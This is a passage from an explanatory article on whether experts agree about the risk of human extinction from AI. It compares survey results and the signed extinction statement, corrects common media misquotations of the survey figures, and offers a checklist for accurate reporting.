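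Two recent expert panels also gave estimates that are hard to reconcile. Saeri and colleagues' experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by late 2030 at 21.5 percent on average. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel used the same damage threshold of $100 billion but a much lower threshold for deaths, at least 50 instead of over a million. Its median expert gave an AI-driven event of that size a 62 percent chance by 2050 and, if it happens at all, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 15 percent by 2031, though the lower threshold should have produced the higher estimate. Part of the explanation may be that Saeri and colleagues report means and counted intangible harms, such as the collapse of democracy.

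Non-response is unlikely to have created the disagreement. The field would agree closely if nearly all the researchers who did not answer the 2023 survey put the risk at about 5 percent, but there is no obvious reason why people with middling estimates would be so much less willing to answer than people with very low or very high ones.

### Is agreement on a small risk enough?

One objection is that this test demands too much. If most researchers see a real chance of extinction, that may be all the consensus anyone needs. The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) took this view of the 2023 survey, reporting a non-trivial chance of an extinction-level event "according to researchers in the field". If most of the engineers who inspect a dam think it has at least a 5 percent chance of failing this year, the town below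 should not wait for them to agree on whether the chance is 5 or 40 percent.

People can agree that a precaution is worthwhile even if their risk estimates differ, as long as they all put the risk above the level that justifies it. That level depends on the precaution. Funding more research is cheap and makes sense even if the probability of extinction is low, whereas halting the development of advanced AI would be very costly and needs a higher probability to justify it. The preferences of the AI researchers surveyed fit this pattern, since 70 percent wanted safety research to have higher priority and only 35 percent preferred slower progress.

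The objection does not justify the word "agree", because about four in ten respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5 percent. If four in ten engineers put the chance of a dam failing that low, the town should still call in a repair crew, but a newspaper would be wrong to report that "engineers agree".

### If the numbers are only guesses

Another objection starts from how unreliable the estimates are. How could such numbers refute a statement that leading scientists signed?

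The survey figures cannot contradict the statement, because its signers gave no probability of extinction. The figures do count against a different claim, that experts agree on how likely extinction is. Using them this way requires only that respondents answered sincerely.

Some of the spread in the answers is surely noise, because the answers may not be stable opinions. Two researchers with the same vague unease might type 2 and 20. But there are also signs of real differences between researchers. The median differed with where they had studied, and random typing would not produce the two clusters of beliefs that Field found.

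Nearly everyone in the 2023 survey answered both the "extremely bad" question and one of the direct questions about an extinction-level outcome. Grace and colleagues have published the anonymised data, so each person's two answers can be compared. If the people who gave high answers to one question also gave high answers to the other, the differences between researchers are at least stable over the length of a questionnaire. If the two answers are nearly unrelated, most of the spread is noise.

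Even that result would not show that the experts agree, because researchers who have no settled opinion about a probability have not reached a consensus on it. Anyone who dismisses the spread as noise also can't cite the 5 percent median as a measure of what researchers believe.

### Experts in what?

The last objection is that knowing how to build AI systems does not make AI researchers experts on human extinction. Grace and colleagues concede much of this, describing their respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting" who may also lack expertise in the non-technical factors that shape AI's future.

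If AI researchers' lack of expertise in politics or epidemiology is a reason to reject the survey, it is also a reason not to rely on the Center for AI Safety's list of signatures. Most of the AI scientists on the list belong to the same profession as the survey respondents, and being more distinguished computer scientists does not give them that expertise.

The objection that AI researchers are the wrong experts would be more useful if another group were the right one and its members agreed. The 2022 forecasting tournament offers the best comparison, because several kinds of specialists answered the same question. The median was 4.75 percent among the 15 specialists in existential risk, 3 percent among the AI experts, 2 percent among the experts in nuclear and biological risks, and 0.38 percent among the superforecasters. The choice of group can therefore change the median more than twelvefold.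 The groups were small, and the plausible range for the existential risk specialists' median ran from 1.9 to 14 percent, so the order of the three expert groups may be due to chance. The gap between those groups and the superforecasters is harder to explain by chance.

In the COVID-19 survey, agreement hardly varied by field. Even among physicists, who have no special knowledge of viruses, 93.5 percent agreed, almost the same as everyone else. When a question is settled, people well outside the specialty also accept the answer. Whether AI will cause extinction is also what the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls a "hybridized question", one that needs evidence from several fields. Computer scientists can judge what future systems may be able to do, biologists how deadly an engineered virus could be, and political scientists whether governments would react in time. A survey of AI authors measures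 what one of these groups believes about the whole question, including the parts outside its expertise.

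## Common misquotations and how to report the comparison

In most published mistakes about the statements and surveys, writers attach a correct number to the wrong people or the wrong question, which can make researchers look more or less alarmed than they are.

### "50 percent of AI researchers"

The best-known case goes back to *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022), which reported the first results of that year's survey in August. The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that failure to control AI would lead to an extinction-level outcome.

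In the March 2023 New York Times essay *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, the historian Yuval Harari and two founders of the Center for Humane Technology asked readers to imagine boarding a plane after half the engineers who built it had warned of a 10 percent chance of a crash (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023). They wrote that the survey had gone to "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", and that half saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI systems.

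Tristan Harris repeated the claim in a talk called *The AI Dilemma*, which he shared as a video that April. The version in the talk was that "50 percent of AI researchers believe" the chance of extinction "from our inability to control AI" is 10 percent or more. On Twitter he shortened this to "50% thought there was a 10% chance EVERYONE DIES", according to Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. BroBible's report on the talk, *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*, omitted the 10 percent figure from its headline.

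The essay kept the word "disempowerment", which most later versions dropped, but it misdescribed the respondents. AI Impacts had contacted authors from two machine-learning conferences, some of them students, and had not selected anyone for working at a leading company. The essay also seems to have attributed the result of one question to another. On the general question about future AI advances, the median of the 149 answers was 5 percent, so at most 74 people, just under half, can have answered 10 percent or more.

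Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute (not the Margaret Mitchell who ignored the 2023 invitation), objected that the claim was based on too few answers. The loss-of-control question had 162 respondents, and Techdirt quotes her as saying that only "81 people estimated the probability as 10% or higher".

Her figure is probably half of 162 rather than an actual count, which would have been somewhat higher. With 162 answers, the median is midway between the 81st and the 82nd. If exactly 81 people had answered 10 percent or more, the 81st answer would be below 10, so the 82nd would have to be above 10 for the median to be 10. Nobody would then have answered exactly 10, which is hard to believe because 10 is such a popular answer.

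The small number of answers is also the lesser problem. Random assignment makes the 162 answers a fair sample of the respondents who got that far, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The 2023 survey largely resolves the concern about size. It put the same question to more people, and 51 percent of the 661 who answered, or about 337, gave a probability of at least 10 percent, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

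The larger sample in 2023 does not justify replacing "respondents" with "AI researchers", because 85 percent of the people contacted did not reply. Mitchell's criticism and Techdirt's complaint about describing 81 people as half of all AI researchers still apply on this point. Anyone who quotes only the loss-of-control question is also choosing the wording that produced the highest figure.

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a different mistake with the same survey. It attributes to "738 attendees" of the two conferences the finding that 48 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The respondents were authors, and only 559 of them answered that question. This gap matters more than the one Mitchell found, because many of the missing 179 had probably quit the questionnaire. If all of them would have answered below 10 percent, the share would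 fall to

$$\frac{0.48 \times 559}{738} \approx 36 \text{ percent}.$$

The site gives the correct year for the survey, but by the time the book came out in 2025, the lower figure of 38 percent from 2023 had been public for more than a year.

### Headlines about 5 percent

Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* and Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* both present a median as an estimate that researchers share. On the "extremely bad" question, 57.8 percent of respondents gave at least 5 percent and 38 percent gave at least 10 percent, so at most one in five can have answered 5 percent. The mean on the general question would equally support the headline "Researchers say there's a 16 percent chance."

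Gizmodo also opens its article with a 5 percent chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". The question about losing control was the only one with a median of 10 percent.

Two other outlets were wrong or unclear about which average they were reporting. Felton (2024), in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, wrote that "the mean prediction put the odds at 5 percent", and gave the same mean for the 100-year question. Five percent was the median for both questions, and the means were 16.2 and 14.4 percent. IT Brew (2024) reported "an average estimate of 5%". This is defensible because a median is a kind of average, but most readers will understand it as the mean.

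Reporting 5 percent as the mean hides the most worried respondents. If the mean were 5 percent, at most one respondent in ten could have answered 50 percent or more, because that many answers of 50 percent would bring the mean to 5 even if everyone else answered zero. With the actual mean of 16.2 percent, the limit is almost one in three.

People can also mistake a median estimate of 5 percent for a share of researchers, as in "only about 5 percent of researchers see a high chance of extinction". AI Impacts warned against this reading in March 2023, noting that it would be much less alarming than the real result. In 2022 the share who saw a high chance was 9 percent if "high" means 50 percent or more, and 48 percent if it means 10 percent or more.

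Even an accurate percentage can mislead if the writer doesn't say which answers it counts. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reported that only 5 percent of researchers believed leading AI models would explain their reasoning truthfully by 2028. That figure counted only those who called it "very likely", meaning a chance above 90 percent. Another 15 percent called it likely.

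Leaving out the cut-off can also make researchers seem less worried. Semafor wrote that nearly 58 percent "agreed that AI could trigger catastrophic consequences", but these respondents had given a probability of at least 5 percent, rather than agreeing with a statement. If "could" means any chance above zero, the share was at least 64 percent. BroBible's headline has the same flaw, because about three quarters of respondents in 2022, not half, saw some chance of an extremely bad outcome.

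### "Our survey suggests not"

In her article, Karanam accurately reports that only 3 percent of UCL respondents said they were "most worried" about existential risk. But the title asks whether AI researchers are concerned about it at all, and answers that the survey suggests they are not. The title omits the word "most", so it doesn't show that respondents were naming a single top worry.

The UCL survey shows how much the question format affects the results. Only 4.0 percent of respondents named privacy as their top worry, but 65 percent selected the use of personal data without consent when they could choose several harms from a list. The reasoning in Karanam's title would also imply that AI researchers are not concerned about privacy. Only 1.4 percent of replies to the open question expressed no worry about AI.

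### Signers and insiders

The proposal for an international agreement on superintelligence used the signatures on the extinction statement as part of its case for a "broad consensus in the field". Writers can easily describe the statement without inferring a consensus from it. Brookings wrote that "hundreds of prominent people" had signed a one-sentence statement and then quoted the sentence, making no claim about anyone who did not sign.

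Writers can also present the views of a few well-placed people as the field's without citing any list, as in Jacob Coxon's September 2026 post about what "the people building AI" believe. Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", which is about four years away. Anthropic's head of alignment endorsed the post, as Forlini reported, but gave an estimate of over 10 percent for the next decade, which lasts until 2036. A report that merged the two posts could easily misattribute to him a 10 percent chance of extinction by 2030. In writing about p(doom), Scribner used the phrase "many AI leaders and researchers", which is safer because it leaves open what the rest think.

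### Corrected sentences

The table sorts the errors by type. The first row has the misreading that AI Impacts warned about, and the other rows have wording from published texts.

| Error | Wording | Corrected sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Share taken for probability | "about 5% of people expect extremely bad outcomes" | The median respondent gave extremely bad outcomes a 5 percent chance. |
| Mean for median | "The mean prediction put the odds at 5 percent" (Felton) | The median was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. |
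| Respondents for the field | "50 percent of AI researchers believe" (Harris) | Of the 661 AI authors who answered this question in 2023, 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or similar disempowerment through loss of control. |
| One question for the whole survey | "738 attendees" (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*) | Of the 559 authors who answered this question in 2022, 48 percent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance. |
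| Cut-off left out | "agreed that AI could trigger catastrophic consequences" (Semafor) | Nearly 58 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. |
| Disempowerment left out | "a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction" (Gizmodo) | The median respondent saw a 5 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. |
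| Top worry for any worry | "Our survey suggests not" (Karanam) | When asked for their greatest worry about AI, about 3 percent of respondents named existential risk. |
| Signers for the field | "broad consensus in the field" (the proposed agreement) | Hundreds of people, including many leading AI scientists, signed a statement calling extinction risk from AI a global priority. |

### A checklist for writers

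Accurate reporting can be brief. Kestin and Soares take two sentences to quote the general question in full and give the number of answers, the median and the mean, omitting only a measure of spread. Scientific American was briefer still, writing that half of respondents "predicted a probability of 5 percent or more", which follows from a median of 5 percent.

Before quoting a figure, a writer should be able to answer six questions:

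1. Whom did the organisers ask, and what share replied? "Respondents" or "AI authors who replied" is safer than "AI researchers".
2. How many people answered this particular question? The total for the whole survey may be several times larger.
3. What was the exact wording? Look for disempowerment, a named cause such as loss of control, and anything respondents had to assume.
4. What was the time limit? If there was none, readers need to know that too, since many will assume the danger is near.
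5. What were the median and the spread? A median alone makes a divided group look united.
6. When did people answer? PYMNTS set the journal version of the 2023 survey beside a Stanford report from 2025, although the answers were two years old by then.

The third and sixth questions apply unchanged to a signed statement. The first question becomes "who signed, and who had the chance to?", though usually only the signatories are known.

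### Two sentences that can stand side by side

For the extinction statement:

> A May 2023 statement calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but gives no probability. By October 2024 about 690 people had signed it, including about 310 whom the Center for AI Safety lists as AI scientists.

For the 2023 survey of AI authors:

> In an October 2023 survey with a 15 percent response rate, 1,321 AI authors estimated the chance, with no time limit, that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5 percent, and the middle half of their answers spanned 19 percentage points.

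It is better to report the consensus statement and the survey result in separate sentences, without a connecting word or phrase. "The survey confirms this" would suggest that respondents had endorsed the statement, although they were not asked to. "But" would suggest that an estimate of 5 percent conflicts with signing, although someone with a much lower estimate could reasonably sign.
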